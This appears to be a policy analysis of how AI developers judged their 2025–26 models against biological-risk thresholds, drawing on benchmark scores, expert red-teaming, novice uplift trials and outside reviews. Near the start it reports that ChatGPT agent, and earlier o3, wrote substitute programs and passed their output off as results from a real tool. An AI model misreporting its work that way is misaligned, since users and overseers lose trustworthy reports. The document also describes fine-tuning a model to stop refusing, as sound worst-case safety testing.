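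The other test results were mixed. On 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Ho and Berg describe as measuring the ability to solve complex laboratory problems, the agent failed, as o3 had. It scored below o3 on small samples from two other SecureBio tests. In that testing the agent apparently began answering after a single short step, without its usual long searches, so those scores may understate its ability. The agent did very well on one design task that involved writing code. On another task it couldn't run the specialised software, so it wrote substitute programs and misrepresented their output as results from the real tool. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

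Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it gave more accurate references than earlier models, including to obscure publications, and could handle several connected requests in a single exchange.

OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its work on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. On questions that needed no tools, they judged it close to a subject-matter expert. Its work was weaker on tasks that required tools, partly because of technical faults and incomplete answers. This counts somewhat against the view that the agent's tools made the difference.

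The experts expected the agent to help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience the most. These groups are more skilled than OpenAI's threshold requires. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgement, and even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars to the agent's mistakes. However, the experts warned that a persistent, resourceful novice could be a real threat. Their assessment is some evidence of uplift, but it is expert opinion about what other people could do.

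SecureBio ran gpt-5-thinking on whole tests instead of small selections, and repeated each test ten times. The ± figures in its results are standard deviations across those runs.

| SecureBio test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% ± 0.9 | 41.4% ± 1.7 | 22.6% |
| Virology, text-only questions | 44.8% ± 3.3 | 46.0% ± 1.8 | not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% ± 2.1 | 53.7% ± 3.2 | 30.8% |
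| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% ± 2.1 | 48.0% ± 1.3 | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% ± 3.3 | 47.6% ± 2.9 | not given |

o3 was ahead on three of the five measures, and the average difference was about a third of a percentage point in its favour. Both models scored far above the human experts wherever SecureBio had a human baseline.

These figures are for the models with their normal safety training. When SecureBio compared versions without refusal training, gpt-5-thinking scored higher on two of the four question sets and lower on the other two. Without refusal training, gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% on the human pathogen test, almost 11 points below the normal version. A test without refusals can understate a model's knowledge if the special training damages its performance.

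Results on the longer tasks were similar. On the coding design task, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 and o3 scored 1.000, both without refusal training. Gpt-5-thinking scored higher than o3 on a harder variant (0.579 to 0.493), lower on a laboratory automation task (0.15 to 0.22), and almost the same on a long virology design exercise (0.825 to 0.830). SecureBio's testers concluded from their own questioning that the two models were broadly similar. With its safeguards on, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in the longer evaluations.

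The outside reports partly support the flag on ChatGPT agent, because the testers saw it do something o3 could not. They don't support any claim that gpt-5-thinking was more dangerous than o3.

### Why the label changed

OpenAI publicly attributed its decision on ChatGPT agent to the accumulation of small improvements, and its decision on gpt-5-thinking to readiness for future updates. Any explanation beyond these is inference, though some inferences fit the evidence better than others.

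Browsing alone can't explain the decisions, because OpenAI rated deep research Medium even though it could browse, and cleared o3 in April even though it could browse and run code. ChatGPT agent added a visual browser, a terminal and the ability to combine them over long tasks. SecureBio's results suggest that this made it better at difficult literature searches. But new tools don't explain both decisions, because OpenAI also flagged gpt-5-thinking, which SecureBio found no stronger than o3.

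The outside testers' findings may have influenced the July decision, although OpenAI did not name them as its reason for the flag. OpenAI reported much more expert testing of the agent's biological abilities than of o3's. Its April evaluations of o3 consisted of the four question sets, though American and British government institutes also had early access to o3 for biological testing. Some of the apparent difference between the models may be because OpenAI tested the agent more thoroughly.

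The state of the safeguards is a more convincing explanation, at least for the timing. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so a High label for o3 in April would have required OpenAI to show that they did before launch. By July it had been running early versions of the safeguards for at least a month, so the label was less likely to delay a release. OpenAI never said that this affected its judgement of the agent's capability. Still, its reason for flagging gpt-5-thinking concerned its own preparation, much as Anthropic had decided to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it finished testing.

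Both decisions are also consistent with the trend OpenAI expected. It had predicted since February that its models would soon cross the threshold, and by June it expected upcoming models to do so. A company that expects this has good reason to apply the label slightly early. On this reading, OpenAI based the decisions on its forecast as well as its measurements.

Outsiders can't settle how much each reason mattered, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would have made it choose High. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. A related critique, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, objects that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, and uses OpenAI's statement about being on the cusp as an example. The objection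 applies especially to o3, because it far outscored experts on SecureBio's tests and OpenAI did not explain why this was compatible with giving novices less than meaningful help.

The similarity between the models could therefore mean either that OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking before they reached the threshold or that it wrongly cleared o3, and the published evidence fits both explanations.

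The compute comparison has to count o3 as cleared, because that was OpenAI's decision, but o3 is a poor example of a model safely below the threshold. The tests show so little change in biological ability between o3 and the flagged models that any difference in compute would mostly mark the point at which OpenAI changed its label. ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, so the two may also differ little in pre-training. A comparison with GPT-4.5 may be more informative, because GPT-4.5 was large but was not a reasoning model.

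In 2026 OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High, and then GPT-Rosalind-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card, the newer model's scores meet or exceed those of GPT-5.5. By then the improvement since o3 was easier to see. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that performance on its question sets exceeded every human expert's score, although its tests of longer tasks were less conclusive.

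## Reading the decisions of Google, xAI and the makers of open-weight models

In 2025, Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro and flagged the closely related Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Anthropic also cleared one model and flagged a close relative that year, so the compute comparison can use a pair from each company, although Google DeepMind probably tested Deep Think harder than Pro.

### Google's early warning on Deep Think

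Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than earlier Gemini models in some areas but had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company's name for thresholds such as CBRN uplift 1, so Pro counts as cleared. People could use the model before they could read this decision. In early April 2025 Google said that it had tested Pro before release and that a model card was coming, but it still had not published one a week later, Fortune reported in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

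Deep Think followed in August. Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests because of "exceptional differences" between this model and Pro, and decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. Reaching the alert threshold only prompts closer study, and the company wrote that it needed more evaluation to tell whether the model had reached the CCL itself. It added safeguards because it could not rule the CCL out, so Deep Think is a flagged model in the same sense as Claude Opus 4.

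The two terms are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* said the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", then more accurately described the biological result as an early warning.

The evidence for the alert came mostly from expert judgement. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google DeepMind reported. Specialists who graded its longer answers often found them more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate, but the model did not consistently get past all the difficult steps. Eight internal and seven external experts then worked through whole attack scenarios with the model. In a survey afterwards, they estimated how much it would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought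 the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of an attack.

Google DeepMind names this exercise, along with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert. It published neither the experts' estimates nor the score that would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell how far Deep Think was above the threshold or how far Pro was below it. As with ChatGPT agent, the experts were estimating how much a model would help someone else. In early results, independent testers found that Deep Think sometimes made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Novices might follow such mistakes without realising it, which would make the model less useful to them.

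Google describes the expert exercise as an addition to its usual tests, so Pro probably never went through the exercise that contributed most to Deep Think being flagged. Deep Think scored higher on the tests both models took, so the difference between them is real, but the extra scrutiny may explain some of the difference in labels.

Google DeepMind seems never to have published a final answer on whether Deep Think reached the CCL. A result for a later Gemini model would not settle this, because the model is different and the framework was revised in September 2025.

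### Grok 4's high scores and missing threshold

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, contains some of the highest biology scores that any developer reported that summer. xAI ran these tests with the safeguards removed and reported separate results for the API version it sells to developers and the version on its website.

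| Test | Human experts | Grok 4, API | Grok 4, website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-Bench, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |

Ho and Berg consider the virology test more informative than the other public question sets that developers commonly use. Taken at face value, Grok 4's scores put it well ahead of gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI flagged and which got about 46% on the text-only questions.

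The scores may not be comparable, though. xAI ran the test itself and might have used different prompts, tools or answer formats. The 11-point gap between two versions of the same model suggests that such details matter considerably. The expert average also comes from the original test, which includes questions with images, while xAI used only the text questions.

xAI called biology its "area of highest concern" and added filters to block help with biological weapons. It gave Grok 4's strong biological capabilities as the reason. This resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI did when they flagged their models, and there is a case for counting Grok 4 as flagged too. But xAI named no level of biological capability that Grok 4 had reached or might have reached. A reader who called the model flagged would be supplying the threshold as well as the decision.

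xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a low risk of malicious use "with these mitigations", which is a judgement about the model and its safeguards together. A very capable model with good safeguards could get the same verdict, so the card doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities either. The judgement is also hard to check, because xAI did not explain how the filters worked or how often they failed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on the 2025 decisions, criticises xAI for this and complains that Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards for Deep Think.

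xAI appears to have published no biological determination for Grok 3. The Grok 4 card mentions that previous generations of Grok were willing to help with serious crimes. This describes how readily those models refused, but not how much help they could have given.

A Grok model probably could not have crossed a biological threshold in the sense used here. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, ties heightened safeguards to the requests a model receives, so a model doesn't trigger them by becoming more capable. xAI has since extended its testing. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a CBRN assessment under the framework, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* covers several further biology tests, including the open-ended version of ProtocolQA that OpenAI uses. These results can help outsiders compare models, but a score can lead to a flag only if the company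 has decided what score or ability would warrant one.

### Testing the worst version of gpt-oss-120b

On 5 August 2025, between flagging ChatGPT agent and flagging gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI cleared and released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI can't withdraw the model or cut off a user who misuses it, and an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing. The monitoring OpenAI uses for ChatGPT agent would be useless on downloaded copies, so it is hard to see how the company could have released gpt-oss-120b with a High rating.

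OpenAI therefore based its decision on the most dangerous version it could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made it. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests until the model almost never refused. It also trained the model to browse the web better and to answer biology questions, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, the task on which the model was furthest behind human experts.

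| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a threat | about 20% | above | lower |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% consensus | between the two | one point higher |
| ProtocolQA | 42% median, 54% consensus | below both | lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% for the 80th-percentile expert | below | lower |
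| Four SecureBio question sets, average | varies | not given as a single figure | about equal |

These comparisons come from Wallace and colleagues, who tested a version from shortly before the end of training. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the released model, o3 has the highest score on tacit knowledge as well. The two documents also describe SecureBio's findings differently. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on the question sets, while the card puts it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", probably because the card also covers SecureBio's longer design tasks and its specialists' own questioning of the model.

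Wallace and colleagues tried to improve the model's performance by asking several copies the same question and taking the most common answer, but this did not help. They also checked whether an attacker could gain much by restoring the biology data that OpenAI had removed from pre-training, about half of several datasets. o4-mini, which was trained without this cut, scored about the same on biology, so the cut probably made little difference. Wallace and colleagues still warn that more pre-training, better tools or a larger set of biology data might have produced a more dangerous model.

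OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. This assessment was more demanding than most, because OpenAI tried hard to make the model fail it. But much of the argument is that the model is no better than o3, which OpenAI had cleared. That offers little reassurance if OpenAI was wrong about o3, which scored about as well as the two models it flagged. The best independent evidence for labeling gpt-oss-120b differently from those two is that it fell short of the experts on both tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, though the flagged models also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA.

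### What the outside reviewers could not find out

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method before the release. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. It added training on faulty procedures, built a new test whose answers were not online, and reran o3 on ProtocolQA with certain websites blocked.

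METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) covers the 17 recommendations METR made. METR thought OpenAI had dealt with five of the six urgent requests. The sixth was for clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them.

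This matters most for ProtocolQA. METR singled out the test because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except this one, which made ProtocolQA look like the deciding one. One recommendation was to drop the test because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused and kept it as a required part of the assessment. Yet the flag on ChatGPT agent shows that OpenAI can treat a model as High without a pass on ProtocolQA, whatever the company's internal thresholds are.

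METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. It examined only the method, and took no position on how capable the model was overall or whether OpenAI should release it.

### Open-weight models from China

OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss-120b would give attackers anything they could not already download. It ran its biology tests on three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them, as released, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. The main exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss-120b was clearly better. SecureBio tested only the DeepSeek model, because the other two came out too late. Even with a web browser, the DeepSeek model averaged about 3 to 5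 percentage points below the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

The comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with the Chinese models. OpenAI used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on these models but didn't fine-tune them, and it gave them no browser in its own tests. Most of gpt-oss-120b's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing, so an attacker who gave a Chinese model a browser might close much of the remaining gap.

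OpenAI took the results to mean that its release would add little to the existing danger, which is a claim about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if marginal risk is the only test, a series of open-weight releases could each look like a small step and together bring open models to High or beyond. OpenAI also reported the three Chinese models' scores without determining whether those models were above or below its threshold.

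### Why a missing determination is missing data

A model can be flagged only if its developer has a threshold, tests the model against it and publishes the result. If any of these conditions is not met, readers cannot conclude anything about the model from the absence of a flag.

Counting models without a published determination as cleared can understate how many would be flagged. Suppose ten models lie above some level of training compute. The developers of five publish determinations and flag all five, while the other developers publish nothing. Among the models with a determination, the flagged share is 5 out of 5. Counting the rest as cleared would cut it to 5 out of 10 without any new information about those models. If every developer had applied a threshold, the number flagged could be anywhere from 5 to 10.

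The error would distort the actual comparison most at the top of the compute range, where outside estimates place Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 4 would count as safe even though it scored far above the experts in biology.

Leaving these models out avoids that error but limits the comparison, because the companies that publish determinations are not a random sample. Human uplift trials, the most direct kind of evidence, are rare even among large developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for such trials at seven companies. It credited Anthropic with one, the planning trial for the Claude 4 models, and found none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI reported one for the models they flagged in August.

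## Checking whether the flagged models really helped novices

Anthropic's planning trial, with 8 to 10 people in each group, was the only human uplift trial behind any of the 2025 flags. In February 2026, two outside groups published larger studies of novices using models from the same generation, one in a laboratory and the other on biology problems at a computer. These studies are the best independent check on whether the models were labeled correctly, which any comparison of their compute depends on.

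### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of how language models affect novices' laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and most studied a science or engineering subject, so they were similar to the people Anthropic's threshold describes.

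Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, without the AI summaries that search engines now show. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and they had to choose supplies from an inventory that included unneeded items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

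The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Each ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the success rate with the internet alone.

| Task | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
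| Molecular cloning (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every range includes 1, so each result is compatible with no effect. Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. In that task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one significant result is fairly weak evidence.

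People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are sequential and a group that is ahead early in a task will often still be ahead later.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect is positive at about 85%. Because they had not planned this analysis in advance, it is only tentative evidence that the AI models helped a little.

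### What the trial could have detected

Active Site chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with models. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few to show anything except a very large effect.

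Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial like theirs would detect a real benefit. If models had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The pooled estimate is more informative. The top of its range, 2.62×, is just below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable. However, Anthropic's limit applies to a whole attempt, while the estimate applies to a single task. Small gains on several necessary tasks could multiply, and three independent gains of 1.42× would come to about 2.9×. The same statistical model shows no sign of this, since its estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32×, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

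The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks. Models might help either more or less with the omitted parts than with the tasks tested. Participants had eight weeks, while Anthropic's threshold assumes an attacker with up to a year.

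The choice of models is the main limitation in using this trial to check the labels. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4 models. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. When the trial began, only Opus 4 had been flagged by its developer. Participants could switch freely between models, and Hong and colleagues do not report success rates for each one, so the trial can't show whether flagged models helped more than cleared ones. The group with access to both kinds did not do dramatically better than the group without either. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so answers blocked by those classifiers can't explain the weak result.

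The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. The funders had no authority over the design. The trial is probably the laboratory study whose results Anthropic called ambiguous when it introduced the third version of its policy.

### Novices at a computer

The computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave a much more striking result. Researchers from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people with little or no scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the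 researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. The time limit ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The table gives average scores on four of the tests, including one of the three coding tasks in the ABC-Bench set.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
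|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One ABC-Bench coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

Accuracy rose from about 5% among novices without models to a little over 17% among those with them, or roughly three and a half times. Both the study's abstract and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The 95% range for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is large even at the low end.

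Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert score, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had only 15 to 30, which makes the result less impressive. The comparison between the two groups of novices doesn't have this problem, but it has others. Only ten people answered the written questions, they knew when they were using models, and the researchers mostly trusted them not to use outside models the rest of the time. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the virology test.

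The study provides more evidence about cleared models than about flagged ones. Claude Opus 4, the flagged model, came out halfway through the study. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to the results. Participants could also use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which their developers had cleared, so most of the improvement must have come from other models. A model could be below its developer's threshold and still help novices a great deal with difficult biology questions.

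This complicates the compute comparison. If cleared models already gave this much help on written tasks, the 2025 line between cleared and flagged models did not mark where such help began. The problem is clearest in OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI measures uplift against a 2021 baseline, so all of o3's help counts. But OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a threat, and answering a hard question correctly is only part of that.

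Nearly 90% of the participants with model access showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so refusals reduced the measured uplift very little for most of them.

### How both studies can be right

Novices in the computer study succeeded by submitting the right answer, while those in the laboratory also had to carry out the work, and a mistake at any stage could ruin the sample. Odds ratios make the two studies' results easier to compare, but the results still differ. The highest odds ratio for any laboratory task, calculated from the published success rates, is about 1.8, for cell culture.

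One reason is that novices don't get all the help a model could give. On most of the problem sets, models working alone scored higher than novices using them. A novice may ask the wrong question, overrule a correct answer or accept a wrong one. In the laboratory trial, two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one, and those who used the models more did not succeed at cell culture significantly more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that the four hours of training in using models may not have been enough.

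The internet was also more useful in the laboratory than on SecureBio's virology questions. People in both laboratory groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. SecureBio had designed its questions so that the answers were not online, and novices with only the internet scored about 5% on them. Long-Form Virology, the one question set on which models did not help, fits this explanation because Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

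The models' inability to supply manual skill only partly explains the laboratory trial's results. Models did worst on molecular cloning, where participants had to work out which materials to use before they could start, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in Hindustan Times, quotes Joe Torres, who helped to lead the trial, as saying that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

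SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. Their account, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. This matters for predicting the effect of later models, because better models will make fewer mistakes in their advice even if they don't improve a novice's practical skill.

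How much the need for practical skill limits misuse is disputed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, with the laboratory and materials provided. Novices may learn basic techniques more easily than sceptics think but still struggle to complete a sequence of them.

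### A test that cleared models had already passed

The Virology Capabilities Test appears in almost every developer's evidence and in the computer study. SecureBio built it from 322 questions, many with images, about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and what to do next. The questions test practical knowledge that virologists pick up through experience and rarely write down. To get credit for a question, the person or model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

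About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22.1% when SecureBio asked them questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet. An expert who gets one statement wrong in a list of six scores zero for the question, and Ho and Berg note that some questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. The average therefore doesn't show how often virologists misjudge problems in their own laboratories. Guessing would get a question right about one time in 16 at best. The novices who had only the internet scored 5.1%, which is hardly better than guessing.

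Language models outscored the expert virologists on the test before any developer flagged a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in February 2025, and o3 scored 43.8% that spring. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions from their own fields. In mid-June 2025, when Opus 4 was the only flagged model, o3 had the highest score.

Developers could still clear such models because this is a rule-out test. A high score shows that a model can pick correct statements from a list, but not that a novice could describe the problem to it accurately and act on the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test for a newer model, describes it as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

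According to the same report, experts scored 21.1% on the text questions alone, so comparing Grok 4 with the experts' average on the full test, as xAI did, probably made little difference.

Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, because its models had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since a score of 43.8% leaves plenty of room for improvement and they find it implausible that half the questions could be faulty. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026, which supports Ho and Berg's view. The test can still rank models by their knowledge of virology, but some time before Anthropic and OpenAI began to flag models, it had stopped being useful for showing that a model was below the threshold.

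### Do the developers' tests measure real risk?

Much of the developers' evidence has this weakness because it comes from automatically graded question sets. Ho and Berg, whose review was written before either study of novices appeared, counted such sets as about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public sets, models' scores rose from below expert level in early 2023 to well above it within two years.

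They consider ProtocolQA more artificial than the virology test. FutureHouse made ProtocolQA by taking published laboratory procedures and inserting errors for the model to find. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could consult the correct procedure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, another common question set, reads more like a science quiz.

Tests that involve people or open-ended tasks could be better evidence, but outsiders know little about them. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep dangerous details secret, but Ho and Berg point out that companies also omit details that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores or who did the testing. Because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to test it lightly, Ho and Berg would trust outside testers more.

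Their review also shows that the labels are only weakly comparable between companies. Developers rarely run each other's private tests. Ho and Berg judged o4-mini to be broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies knows how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. If each company had tested the other's model, the labels might have differed.

Ho and Berg accept the sceptics' objection about physical skill and laboratory access but think it can be taken too far. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as far more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable equipment. Ho and Berg expected laboratory trials to help but not to settle the question. A trial might overstate uplift by providing equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it by ending too soon and using people less determined than an attacker.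 Both concerns apply to the trial that Hong and colleagues later published.

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they have to decide before laboratory trials can show whether a model helps novices. Once quick tests can no longer rule out that it does, waiting for a trial means releasing the model without extra protection in the meantime.

This is a convincing reason for safeguards. The laboratory results do not show that the companies were wrong, because the trial could have missed a doubling of success and so cannot rule out meaningful help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since a more skilled user or better software might get more out of the same models.

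But the same precaution could have justified flagging o3 in April 2025, and o3's virology score and the help that cleared models gave novices at a computer strengthen that case. The difference in training compute between a flagged model and a cleared one therefore doesn't measure how much extra compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

### Evidence on models from 2026

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from SecureBio and RAND's work on the earlier trial's transcripts, in which Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave correct advice more often than mid-2025 models, including on the choice of materials that had held participants back. This removes one likely cause of the weak result, but it does not show that novices would now succeed, because they would still have to recognise good advice and carry it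 out.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift is well above anything the 2025 trial suggests for a typical laboratory task.

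## Estimating training compute from cost, hardware and benchmark scores

The Claude and GPT models have no published compute totals, so outsiders estimate them from the cost of the training run, the number of chips used and for how long, or the finished model's benchmark scores. Most of the available estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. The list had 33 entries in mid-2025. None of the three methods separates pre-training from reinforcement learning, which needs its own estimate in reasoning models.

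### Working back from the cost

To turn the cost of a training run into FLOP, divide it by the price of renting one chip for an hour, then multiply by the work a chip does in that hour:

compute ≈ (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Its peak speed is about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the common format for training. Real runs achieve only part of this peak because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share they achieve is called utilisation, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. In its study of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI treats a price of $2 per H100-hour as the industry norm.

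Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic cleared in February 2025, is a good case for this method. An early version of One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs*, a newsletter article by Ethan Mollick, counted it among the first models to take more than 1e26 FLOP. Anthropic then told Mollick that the model was not that large and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". If that means $40 million, the arithmetic is:

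$40 million ÷ $2 = 20 million H100-hours

20 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

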